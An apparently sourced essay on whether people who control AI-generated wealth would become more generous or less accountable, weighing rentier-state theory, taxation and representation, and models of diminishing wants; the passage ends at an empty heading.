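# Would AI-driven wealth make those who control it more benevolent or less accountable?

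## What the question asks

Governments rely heavily on taxes on their citizens' earnings, and companies rely on their workers. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do most of the work, the income would go to the people who own the machines or govern the places where they are located, and those people would need much less from everybody else. Researchers disagree about whether they would then treat everybody else better or worse. Some who study oil-funded states argue that rulers who need less from their people are less accountable to them. Some who study how values change with prosperity argue that rich and secure people are better able to care about more than themselves. Both claims could be true, because the first is about what other people can make the powerful do and the second is about what the powerful want to do.

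### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, beyond the cost of production. If a well produces oil for $10 a barrel and the world price is $70, the $60 difference is rent. It goes to whoever controls the well, however little they did to earn it.

Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, applied the idea to governments. He defined a rentier state as one where rents dominate the economy, the rents come from abroad, only a few people help to produce them, and the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil exporters of the time fitted this definition closely. By his figures, oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue and employed at most 2 or 3 percent of the workforce.

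Beblawi required the rent to come from abroad because rent that a country's own people pay can last only while those people produce something. An AI-rich country might not meet that condition, since its companies would sell at home as well as abroad. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay that likens AI to oil, defines a rentier state more loosely, as one that lives mainly on rents instead of taxes from its citizens. The looser definition seems good enough here because income from machines, like foreign rent, would arrive whether or not most citizens were productive.

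The citizens of such a state lack leverage, meaning anything the powerful need that people can withhold or threaten: work, taxes, votes, military service, or simply quiet. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, points out that states have historically needed their citizens' labor, taxes and military service, and that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces. A ruler with oil can do without most people's taxes but still needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders. AI that could do those jobs too would remove more leverage than oil does.

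### Transformative AI and its controllers

Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reserve the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. They noted in September 2026 that this had not happened yet. The broader definition is enough to raise the question, since a government's finances would change well before the last job disappeared.

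They argue, roughly, that production needs both physical equipment and thinking to direct it, and that neither is worth much without the other. As long as humans must do some of the thinking, they can charge for it. Once AI can do all of it, thinking becomes plentiful and equipment becomes the bottleneck, so the share of income going to the owners of computing hardware and robots approaches 100%. This deliberately simple model assumes no government intervention and AI that grows faster than human skill, and it leaves open how competitive markets would be. Fierce competition could push prices down toward cost and shrink the rent in the strict sense, but the income would still not go to workers.

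The wealth would also go to few people. Labor is spread about as evenly as an asset can be, because everyone has one brain. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini indexes of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. They expect AI ownership to be more concentrated than ownership of capital in general.

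The controllers are the people who decide how to use AI systems and the wealth from them. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of companies in the United States and China dominate AI development, so the most likely controllers are those companies' founders, large shareholders and senior staff, together with the officials who tax and regulate them. *The Intelligence Curse* adds the companies that supply chips, robots and electricity. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI companies, chip makers and related firms with about $3 trillion in yearly revenue and a market value of about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He put John D. Rockefeller's fortune at about 2 percent of American output at the time. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei estimated that Elon Musk's fortune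 had already passed that.

### Wanting to give and having to give

Benevolence is willingness to benefit others without compulsion. Accountability is the power of people to find out what rulers or firms do, and to reward, punish or remove them. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe it as the right of some people to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether those others have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability, unlike benevolence, therefore does not depend on anyone's motives.

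Benevolence and accountability are separate, so they can combine in four ways. A hypothetical country of five million people, where one company owns the AI that does nearly all the paid work, can illustrate them.

- Benevolent and accountable: ministers tax the company and pay every adult a dividend, and the founder, who thinks the tax too low, adds a fund for hospitals. When auditors find that the payments never reached the outer islands, the minister responsible loses her seat.
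- Benevolent and unaccountable: the founder governs through a council that she appoints. She pays each household double what it used to earn and builds better hospitals than the country ever had. The accounts are secret, there are no more elections, and a family whose payment fails to arrive can write her a letter.
- Accountable without benevolence: the owners would gladly keep everything. They pay the dividend in full and on time, because parliament could take over the data centers and has threatened to do so before.
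- Neither: the owners and the ministers split the income between them, machines guard their compounds, and everyone else grows what food they can.

Families in the second version are richer than when they had jobs, and the founder may well care about them more than their old employers did. They have also lost every way to make her do anything. Her country is more benevolent and less accountable than the one it replaced, so "both" is a legitimate answer to the question.

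The third version involves nobody we would call kind, and it is the closest to ordinary commercial life. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* reproduces Adam Smith's 1776 remark that we expect our dinner from these tradesmen's regard to their own interest, not from their benevolence. This works because the customer has money the butcher wants. If customers lose their wages, the arrangement ends unless a law or a vote puts something in place of those wages.

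Real oil states vary across a similar range. The Intelligence Curse contrasts Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, with Oman, where an autocrat expanded public services quickly, and with Equatorial Guinea, where a president's small entourage has monopolized the money. Oman is hard to place because a ruler may build clinics out of kindness or because he fears a revolt. Acting from the second motive is called co-optation, which means buying support or quiet with benefits instead of sharing power. The clinics look the same either way, so telling the motives apart would require knowing what the ruler does after the threat has gone.

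Generosity can also weaken accountability. By Beblawi's account, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait decided in the early 1950s to share part of the oil income with the population, and won over notable families by having the state buy their land at prices largely unrelated to its market value. Gulf governments later provided free or very cheap schooling and health care, often of good quality. Beblawi described the state as handing out favors "through the ruler's benevolence", and thought that citizens who paid virtually no tax demanded far less of a say in politics. He based that link on the history of taxation and representation, not on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar pattern in a state that relies on AI to govern. Crime and petty corruption would fall and services would become more efficient, so the state might well look benevolent, while citizens would find it harder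 and harder to influence.

Amodei, who is likely to control some of this wealth, has addressed both benevolence and accountability. He and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, which counts as benevolence if they carry it out. In the essay that mentions the pledge, he also warned that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. The pledge would not restore that leverage, because donors ordinarily still choose where their money goes. Amodei seems to accept this, since he also argued for progressive taxation and wrote that those at the front of the boom should be willing to give away their power along with their wealth.

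### Why the difference matters to the recipient

Even if the money arrives either way, recipients have one reason to care whether the giver is accountable, which is that the giver can stop. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined the best case he could, a despot who allowed a free press, local self-government and even an elected council. He argued that the subjects would still hold all of it "on sufferance", since the despot could lawfully take it back at any moment. Payments from a controller of AI wealth could end without her turning cruel, if she died, sold her stake or came to prefer some other cause. People who had gone twenty years without a job would then have little to bargain with.

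The other reason is that givers make mistakes. Mill observed that a monarch could rule well without supervision only if he were both good and correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district. He held that people's interests are secure from neglect only when they can stand up for those interests themselves and are in the habit of doing so. Smith had noticed a similar problem with charity, which keeps a beggar alive but does not bring him things as he needs them. The beggar has to swap the old clothes he is given for others that fit, or for food.

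AI might weaken part of Mill's case. Someone who controlled enough of it could know far more about every household than any nineteenth-century king did, and might notice the missing payment before the family did. But they could know about a mistake without having to fix it, and some mistakes are about what people ought to want. If a founder believes that everyone should live in her model towns, for example, better data on the towns will not correct that belief.

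Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) go further. Their stock example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, is a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. The slave is better off than one with a brutal master, but on their view he is not free, because his master can still treat him however he pleases. Their remedy is to make the master "less of a master" by curbing his power or reducing other people's dependence on him, not by making him a nicer person.

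Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that this is an obscure way of talking about security. They ask what else a slave is missing if he can be sure that nobody will interfere with him. Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading modern defender, answers that the slave of an exceptionally kind master may be quite secure but still has a master. Someone who sides with the critics can still worry about AI wealth. A person who cares only about income and health could accept a benevolent controller if the benevolence was sure to last through changes of mind and owner. But it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that without giving someone else the power to enforce it, which would make the controller accountable.

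Accountability also has a gap, because it serves the people who can enforce it. A government that answers faithfully to its voters may do nothing for foreigners, future generations or animals. If a few countries host the most important AI companies, most people will be foreigners to the governments that oversee those companies. Growiec and colleagues remark that inequality within a country behind the technological frontier is the same whether the gains go to foreign owners or to AI systems acting on their own behalf. People there could vote out their own ministers and see little change. Unless they had something else to trade or threaten, they would depend on the benevolence of outsiders, however well American or Chinese institutions worked.

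### Three answers and the evidence for them

The dependence answer is that powerful people look after those they need, so controllers of AI-driven wealth who need hardly anyone will be accountable to hardly anyone and will eventually give little. The abundance answer is that people with more than enough find it easy to care about others, so vast wealth will make its controllers more generous. The institutions answer is that the elections, courts and laws in place when the wealth arrives will determine who shares in it.

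Nobody has observed any of these under transformative AI, so the evidence comes from similar cases, each of which differs from the AI case in some way. Governments of oil states can do without most of their people's taxes, but they still need human soldiers and officials. In tax experiments, researchers vary whether a leader's budget comes from the participants' own money or from a windfall, meaning revenue that arrives without effort or consent from citizens, and then test whether participants check on the leader and punish waste. The sums are small, and the leader usually has no police. Surveys of values can show whether people in richer societies put less weight on security and more on other things, but the respondents are mostly ordinary citizens, who would not control the AI-driven wealth. Evidence on the conduct of very rich people comes from a group more like the controllers, although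 they still pay taxes and need employees.

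## The case that rulers look after the people they need

The dependence view holds that governments do most of what they do for ordinary people because they need something from them. They build schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and many extended the vote around the time of wars for which they needed soldiers. The view draws heavily on the work of researchers trying to explain why the oil states of the Middle East had grown rich without becoming democratic.

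### States that live on rent

Economists in the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) credits Hussein Mahdavy with giving the term its current meaning. In a 1970 study of Iran, Mahdavy applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. These rents usually come from oil, but they also include fees from ships passing through the Suez Canal.

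Beblawi's later definition, in a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani, added the condition that few people produce the rent. As Ross points out, the definition excludes countries that depend on crop exports, because farming yields little rent, the money mostly goes to private sellers, and the work requires many workers. A government that depends on coffee exports still needs coffee growers, while one that depends on oil needs a small number of engineers, who may well be foreigners.

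Beblawi thought that living on rent also changes how citizens try to get ahead. In the Gulf states he described, foreigners needed a local sponsor to practice a trade, and the sponsor lent his name in return for a share of the proceeds. Most citizens who wanted a government job got one. During Kuwait's stock market boom, the government allotted every citizen shares in new companies, and people who did not want theirs sold the right to them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Income in such an economy comes more from position and connections than from work, so a citizen may gain more by courting an official than by campaigning for a parliament.

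### Taxpayers who can say no

The other half of the theory explains why governments without oil share power. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled a government that needs revenue from citizens who would prefer not to pay. The government may do better by adopting policies the taxpayers like, in return for more willing payment, than by sending in collectors. Taxpayers get better terms if their assets are easy to move, so a merchant who can ship his silver to another port can get more from the king than a farmer whose wealth is in land.

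The rise of parliaments in Western Europe inspired the model. In seventeenth-century England, kings tried to raise money without Parliament through forced loans, property seizures and the sale of monopolies. After a civil war and a second overthrow of the crown in 1688, Parliament strengthened its own position before offering the throne to William and Mary. Taxpayers then put up with higher taxes. In Russia, where most wealth was farmland and the peasants could not leave, the state bargained with the nobles instead. It gave them land and power over the peasants, and they helped it extract revenue.

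Bates and Lien meant the model to explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins, since it shows how particular groups can gain control over policy. A ruler with a new source of income still has to deal with whoever can withhold it. By the same logic, if AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes and could threaten to move their operations abroad, they would have a great deal of say over policy and former workers would have very little.

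Not all historians accept the English story. A research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network describes England in the 1200s, when its parliament was taking shape, as close to what people now call an authoritarian, "extractive" regime. According to the summary, financial ties between privileged families and the crown helped make parliament effective. If so, the usual account of strong subjects pressuring a weak and penniless king is wrong about parliament's beginnings, though it could still be right about 1688.

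Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how governments spent the money. Predatory taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. This counts against the simple claim that taxation leads to representation. It counts less against Bates and Lien's argument, in which taxpayers gain a voice because they have something they can take elsewhere, which peasants usually do not.

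### What oil money buys

Ross sorted earlier case studies into three effects, and his statistical tests gave each tentative support. One of these, the rentier effect, keeps people content or disorganized. It includes Beblawi's point that people who pay little tax demand less of a say. Jill Crystal found that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, by contrast, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and Laurie Brand reports that demands for representation grew.

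A government with oil can also spend heavily on patronage, and it can leave little room for businesses and associations that might organize against it. Scholars disagree about whether rulers restrict these groups on purpose. Kiren Chaudhry wrote that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against a local business class in Libya, but thought the state's own ventures held it back.

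The repression effect is that people in oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else does, but their government can afford to repress them. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its armed forces and trained a special presidential guard.

Ross took the modernization effect from Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist who argued that development leads to democracy through education and specialized jobs. People in such jobs get used to thinking for themselves, and their skills give them bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without creating many such jobs, so its citizens may never acquire that power. AI, by contrast, would take specialized work away from people who already have the education and some practice in organizing. Nobody knows how long their habits of independent thinking and organizing would last without the bargaining power.

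The Intelligence Curse quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who note that researchers make opposite predictions about what rulers do with oil money. Beblawi and Luciani's tradition predicts that rulers will pacify the whole population with generous welfare. Formal models, including one by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, predict that a small elite will take the money and neglect everyone else.

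Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain rulers' behavior by how many supporters they need to stay in office. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on his supporters. If he needs 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each $1 million. If he needs ten million voters, he can give each only $100, and he would probably please them more by building hospitals and roads that they can all use. A ruler with few supporters would ordinarily still need a productive population to tax, but oil revenue removes that need. He may even think schooling is a bad idea, because educated people are better at organizing. If AI replaced officers and officials, he might need to please only the few people able to turn the machines against him.

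### The same argument about AI

The Intelligence Curse, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives two reasons why powerful organizations care about ordinary people. People offer a return, usually in taxes or profits, and they affect who holds power, by voting or by posing a credible threat. Companies have similar reasons to look after their employees. Software firms, for example, have done their employees' laundry, presumably because those employees could leave.

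AI that does people's jobs would remove the state's return on investing in them. Drago and Laine consider the objection that some jobs are safe because people want a human to do them, such as teaching their children. They answer that even if most parents still wanted human teachers, the state would lose its incentive to fund schools, since it would no longer get its money back through the pupils' taxes. As a warning sign, they suggest watching how much revenue governments get from companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. This share is a crude guide to how a government behaves, since democratic Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil.

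Another reply is that AI companies will want as many customers as they can get. The investor Marc Andreessen gives the example of Tesla, which has an incentive to sell its cars to as many people as possible. Ng, in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, answers that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one. Ng, a prominent AI researcher, hopes to keep people earning by making AI tools cheap and teaching as many people as possible to use them. That seems a good plan as long as a person with AI produces more than the AI does alone.

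Skilled people also have leverage today because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. The best people are rare and hard to identify, and many care about things other than pay. An owner who could copy an excellent AI engineer as many times as his computers allowed would have much less trouble getting talent. The copies would also be less likely to resign on principle.

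Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from money to the rest of what governments do. People influence a government openly by voting, but also simply by carrying out its work. The researchers think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

A government that needs police and soldiers cannot do too much harm to the groups it recruits them from, or they may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Automated forces would weaken that restraint and soldiers' ability to refuse orders, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started. Judges and clerks in courts and government offices can also restrain a government, because they use their own judgment when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws could become so complicated that people would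 struggle to deal with them directly.

If people lose their wages, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for it. They conclude that this remedy would protect people from the market by making them rely more on the state, just as the state was losing its own reasons to listen to them.

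David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Wilbin in August 2025 that such payments could also set citizens against one another. He compared citizens to baby birds in a nest, competing for the same food, but conceded that they might instead join forces to ask for more in total. He also thought that governments tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have to go to work. He expected that if 30 or 40 percent of people had all day to block roads, a state would have to restrict protest or collapse. People might therefore lose their political freedom because not working had made them too effective as activists, which is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that they would become irrelevant.

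### Did need produce democracy?

Duvenaud argues that schooling and political rights spread because they made countries richer and stronger in war, so their rivals had to keep up. As he put it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He denies that people won their rights mainly because rulers came to believe in them. If they had, this case would be weaker, since the belief might outlast the need.

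The Intelligence Curse cites an older example from research on ancient metalworking. According to that research, bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, and economic inequality fell. If this is right, ordinary people gained from a change in weapons that didn't require anyone's moral views to change.

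*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) gives a more detailed account of modern democracy, reviewing research on why elites have agreed to share power. One reason was that economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from poor people's votes. Wealth also became easier to move abroad, which limited how heavily voters could tax it. (Oil wells cannot be moved, which may help to explain why the Gulf monarchies have never felt safe enough to share power.) Governments also needed mass armies, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. Giving soldiers the vote made the state's promises to them believable, because they could use it after the war to claim what they were owed. Finally, industry needed educated workers. This is perhaps the weakest explanation, since, as von Knebel notes, a factory owner who backed public schools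 might wait decades for the benefit and then share it with his competitors.

Large-scale automation would work against each of these. It could concentrate ownership, which would give the rich more to lose from democracy, and it would reduce the need for soldiers and educated workers. Von Knebel acknowledges that countries still compete fiercely for AI engineers, but that gives leverage to the engineers, not to the population at large. He also suggests that elites might keep providing basic services, much as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable because people would support them. Under that scenario, rulers would show some benevolence, or at least co-opt the population, without being accountable to it.

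He is less sure about the role of revolution. He cites research that treats reform in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an effort by elites to head off unrest, but doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership seems a poor test, though, since people can strike, riot or refuse to pay taxes without guns. If fear of revolt did matter, AI policing would threaten democracy even in a country that still needed its workers.

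Rulers' need for workers and soldiers does not fully explain whom states look after. Democracies pay large pensions to people who have stopped working and will never fight, largely because those people vote. The vote may have first been granted in return for military service, but it now gives leverage to people who perform none. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, and that the Enlightenment mattered. They think incentives win in the long run, but they do not say how long that is, and a few generations would make a great difference to the people alive when the machines arrive. Von Knebel warns that democracy is so recent that it offers few cases to generalize from.

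They answer the inertia argument by pointing to competition. A country that spends heavily on people who produce nothing may fall behind one that spends the same money on data centers and weapons, so even a ruler who wants to be generous may feel unable to afford it. But the pressure depends on how much supporting people costs compared with everything else. Duvenaud expects the early years to look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so large that people must compete with it for something basic such as land or energy, though he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument.

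### A ruler's budget

The comparison with oil tends to conflate a government having money from elsewhere with a population's work being worth little. A small model can separate the two. It is only an illustration, and none of the writers above proposed it.

Imagine a selfish ruler who spends an amount g on schools, roads and clinics. His people then produce 2a√g, where a is their productivity. The square root means that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. He taxes what they produce at a rate t and also collects rent N, so he keeps

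N + 2ta√g − g.

An extra unit of spending brings him ta/√g in tax. He should keep spending until that falls to 1, the cost of the unit, so the best g is (ta)². The table shows the results for different tax rates and levels of productivity.

| Tax rate (t) | Productivity (a) | Spending on people (g) | Output | Tax collected | Left to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 36 | 240 | 72 | 168 |
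| 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 8 | 72 |

When productivity halves, the ruler cuts his spending to a quarter, from 36 to 9. As productivity approaches zero, so does his spending. The rent N does not affect how much he spends. Drago and Laine ask why a ruler would seek money from his people when he can get it from the ground. In this model, a ruler with an oil field still spends 36 on productive people because he wants their taxes as well as the oil money.

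Rent could still reduce spending on schools indirectly. If the ruler uses his oil money to cut the tax rate to 0.1 and keep people quiet, schools become a worse investment for him and he spends only 4. He would also spend less if oil drew people out of productive work and into government jobs with little to do. But a poor ruler who could not borrow 36 might need rent to build the schools at all.

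AI that makes people's work worthless lowers *a* directly. Before that, it might raise *a*, since people with good tools produce more. In a simplified simulation in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A ruler might spend more on his people for some years while wages are rising, and observers could easily take this as evidence against the theory.

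The model so far leaves out the chance that the ruler loses power, and rent matters again once that is included. Suppose holding office is worth 1,000 to him. If one unit of spending on welfare cuts his risk of being overthrown by 0.1 percentage points, it saves him 1 on average, which just covers its cost. If a unit spent on repression cuts the risk by 0.2 points, it saves him 2, so he hires police instead.

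If rent raises the value of office to 3,000, a unit of welfare saves 3 and a unit of repression saves 6. Both are now worth buying, but he still buys repression first. He turns to welfare when it would achieve more than further repression, perhaps because everyone dangerous is already being watched or because his soldiers have begun to refuse orders. Rent gives him more to protect, but the choice between welfare and force depends on their relative cost. Cheap and obedient AI policing would favor force. Elections he could not cancel would favor welfare, because voters could remove him for neglecting them and policing would not win them back.

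## The case that abundance makes the powerful generous

The ruler in the model above was completely selfish, so he funded schools only to raise tax revenue and welfare only to stay in office. The abundance view keeps the rest of the model but assumes that he also cares about other people, though too little for anyone to notice while he still has things to buy for himself. With enough money, the argument goes, even that slight concern would lead him to spend most of it on others.

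People who hold this view expect the powerful to do more good without becoming exceptionally virtuous. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), starts from the premise that humans are "generally not evil, just lazy". It argues that people tolerate suffering when preventing it takes effort, but most will make a small effort to reduce it. As technology lowers the effort required, the same people will therefore do more good.

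They would also have far more to give. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the galaxy's 400 billion stars among the world's 3,000 billionaires. Each would get about 130 million, so a billionaire who kept a million could give away more than 99 percent. Alexander admits that this is science fiction, but the argument also works on a smaller scale. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI could make today's inequalities permanent, but it accepts that if AI made the United States rich enough, the few wealthy Americans who care about foreign causes might be able to end material poverty.

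Some researchers also think that growing up secure changes people's values, or that prosperity leads people to care about more beings. The argument here doesn't depend on either claim, because it applies to people whose values and concerns stay the same as they get richer.

### When wants run out

The fullest version of this argument is in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of very advanced AI could go well. It argues that most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and that the selfish ones usually fade faster as people satisfy them. A second house pleases its owner less than the first did, but vaccinating a second child does as much good as vaccinating the first. Once more money adds little to a person's own satisfaction, even a weak wish to help others should outweigh the wish to spend more on themselves.

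Take a controller with a fortune W who spends c on herself and gives away the rest. Suppose her satisfaction is

ln(c) + α(W − c).

With the natural logarithm, ln, each doubling of her own spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Another dollar for herself therefore adds 1/c, which shrinks as she spends more, while another dollar given away always adds α. She should spend on herself until the two are equal, at c = 1/α, and give away everything beyond that.

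If α is one billionth, she keeps $1 billion for herself and gives away the rest, which is 90 percent of a $10 billion fortune and 99.99 percent of a $10 trillion one. Yet she is hardly generous by temperament, because if she had only $50,000 to spend, she would value a dollar for herself 20,000 times as much as a dollar for somebody else. If AI made helping people ten times cheaper, α would rise tenfold and she would keep only $100 million.

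Skeptics reply that people in rich countries have far more than their ancestors did and still spend most of it on themselves, their families and their friends. The formula is consistent with this, because someone with this α gives nothing until she has more than $1 billion. But under the formula, the owner of $10 billion would give away nearly all of it, whereas Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. Some plan to leave money to charity when they die, but that is weaker evidence of benevolence, since they will have no other use for it by then. So either α is usually much smaller than one billionth or the formula has the wrong functional form.

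How quickly the controller's wants fade as she has more to spend matters a great deal. Suppose she still values her own dollar 20,000 times as much as someone else's when she has $50,000 to spend, but her wants fade at a different speed.

| If she spends four times as much on herself, the value to her of one more dollar falls to | She stops spending on herself at | Share of a $10 trillion fortune she gives away |
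|---|---|---|
| one half | $20 trillion | none |
| one quarter (the logarithm) | $1 billion | 99.99% |
| one sixteenth | about $7 million | more than 99.9999% |

Three people who behaved identically on an ordinary income could therefore do very different things with $10 trillion. Observing how people spend ordinary incomes won't show which of the three a future controller of AI wealth would resemble.

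### A fixed share of an enormous fortune

A donor may also care less about the hundredth hospital she funds than about the first. If her satisfaction is ln(c) + β ln(W − c), where W is her wealth, c is what she spends on herself and β is the weight she puts on giving, she is most satisfied when she gives away the fraction β/(1 + β) of her wealth. That fraction stays the same however rich she becomes, so if β is 1/99, she gives 1 percent.

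This seems closer to how people behave now. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) observes that people who learn that a charity does enormous good per dollar very rarely cut their own spending to give to it. They seem to set aside a certain share of their money for good causes, regardless of how much good it can do.

Even so, 1 percent of a $1,000 trillion fortune is $10 trillion, or $1,250 for each of 8 billion people. A single payment of that size would not replace anyone's wages for long. Paid every year, it would more than double the income of anybody living on $3 a day, and the fortune would keep growing as long as it earned more than its owner spent and gave away. This is probably the most robust version of the abundance case, since it requires only a stable habit of giving and a great deal of money. But it also assumes that the owner divides the money equally among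 everyone, and she might prefer to spend it on something else, such as endowing an opera house.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander reassures readers who fear that a few oligarchs will capture the wealth from AI. Amodei has pledged 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate (less than the 80 percent he and his co-founders have promised), so Alexander's worst case is owning "a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". The joke depends on the size of the fortune, since 10 percent of $1 trillion is only $12.50 for each person on Earth.

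### Wants that never run out

Some selfish wants may not fade at all. Forethought points out that a person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more and more blissful copies of herself. She might also want to collect galaxies or build shrines to her own image. If the value of another dollar spent on such things stays even slightly above α, she will satisfy her ordinary wants and then spend the rest of her money on them, however rich she gets.

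People also want positional goods, which are valuable because other people have less of them. A controller who wants the largest art installation in the galaxy needs a bigger one whenever her rival builds one that surpasses it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that fashion could keep changing long after technology had stopped, because fashion leaders drop whatever becomes popular.

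Alexander does not think unequal ownership of prestige goods, such as ancient artifacts or land on Earth, would be a particularly malign form of inequality. He seems right about artifacts. When two trillionaires bid up the price of an old painting, the seller gets the money and the bidding uses up no steel or electricity. A contest to build the largest monument or army uses up steel and electricity that the rest of the population may need.

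The wish for control is a harder problem, because giving the fortune away works against it. A controller could pay everyone a handsome income and still keep the shares that give her power. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a response to a scenario about the future of AI, objects to accepting a permanent underclass in exchange for a wonderful future, even if its members are rich by 2026 standards. In the scenario, the wealthy end up controlling space because other people can trade them their claims to it for assets on Earth. The response points out that allowing such sales is a choice. A rule against them would protect people who might otherwise sell early and regret it, which the buyers' generosity would not guarantee.

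Altruists might still come to own more of the world without anyone changing their mind, because people who care about the distant future have a reason to save. If one fortune grows at 5 percent a year and an equal one grows at 3 percent because its owner spends more, the first will be about seven times as large after a century. Forethought accepts that this could favor altruists, but notes that a patient person may be saving for herself or for a misguided ideology. The people who control AI-driven wealth may also make their most important decisions long before a century has passed.

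Distance could also make the powerful more generous. Shulman suggested that people might fill far-off regions of space with very happy beings, partly because those regions are hard to exploit for the benefit of anyone back home. That would be benevolence on an enormous scale, but it would go to future beings in other galaxies, and people on Earth who had lost their jobs might get none of it.

### One giver or many

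AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought uses a simple model to explore who would pay for such a good. In the model, the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, who can buy three things. The first is ordinary comforts, each extra dollar of which adds less satisfaction. The second is computer simulations of themselves, which stay just as appealing however many they buy, though nobody values anyone else's. The third is a shared good, such as new civilizations full of flourishing people, which everyone values slightly. Each person values a dollar of their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

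| Who decides | Ordinary comforts | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who pay together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An agreement changes the outcome because for each dollar a person contributes, every other person contributes one too. She gets $10 billion of the shared good for $1, which is enough to outweigh her preference for simulations. The single owner has nobody to make this bargain with, so she spends all her money on herself.

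Each person would still prefer to keep her money while everyone else paid. Forethought found that voluntary contracts would usually fail in large groups, so it favors governments that tax people to fund what they vote for. In this model, slightly benevolent people become very generous only when they can enforce an agreement that everyone contributes. This counts against the hope that a few unaccountable owners would be generous on their own.

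Concentrated wealth can fund more of a shared good than evenly divided wealth if selfish wants have a firm ceiling. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth, and each person wants exactly one for herself and values a unit of the shared good at a hundredth of that. A single owner keeps one unit and gives 99. Fifty equal owners each keep one unit and give one, for a total of 50. Even if they could all agree to give up the unit they keep, each would refuse, because the 50 extra units of the shared good would be worth only half as much to her as her own unit. But under a single owner, the other forty-nine people each lose a unit they would have kept, and whether the shared good makes up for it depends on what the owner chooses to fund.

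According to Forethought, a surprising number of people who read drafts of its 2025 essay thought even a global dictator might do well under good conditions, since AI advisers could help him work out what was truly valuable. The essay gives two reasons for doubt. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and people often don't want to follow advice about what is truly valuable. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

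### Would the secure stop fighting for power?

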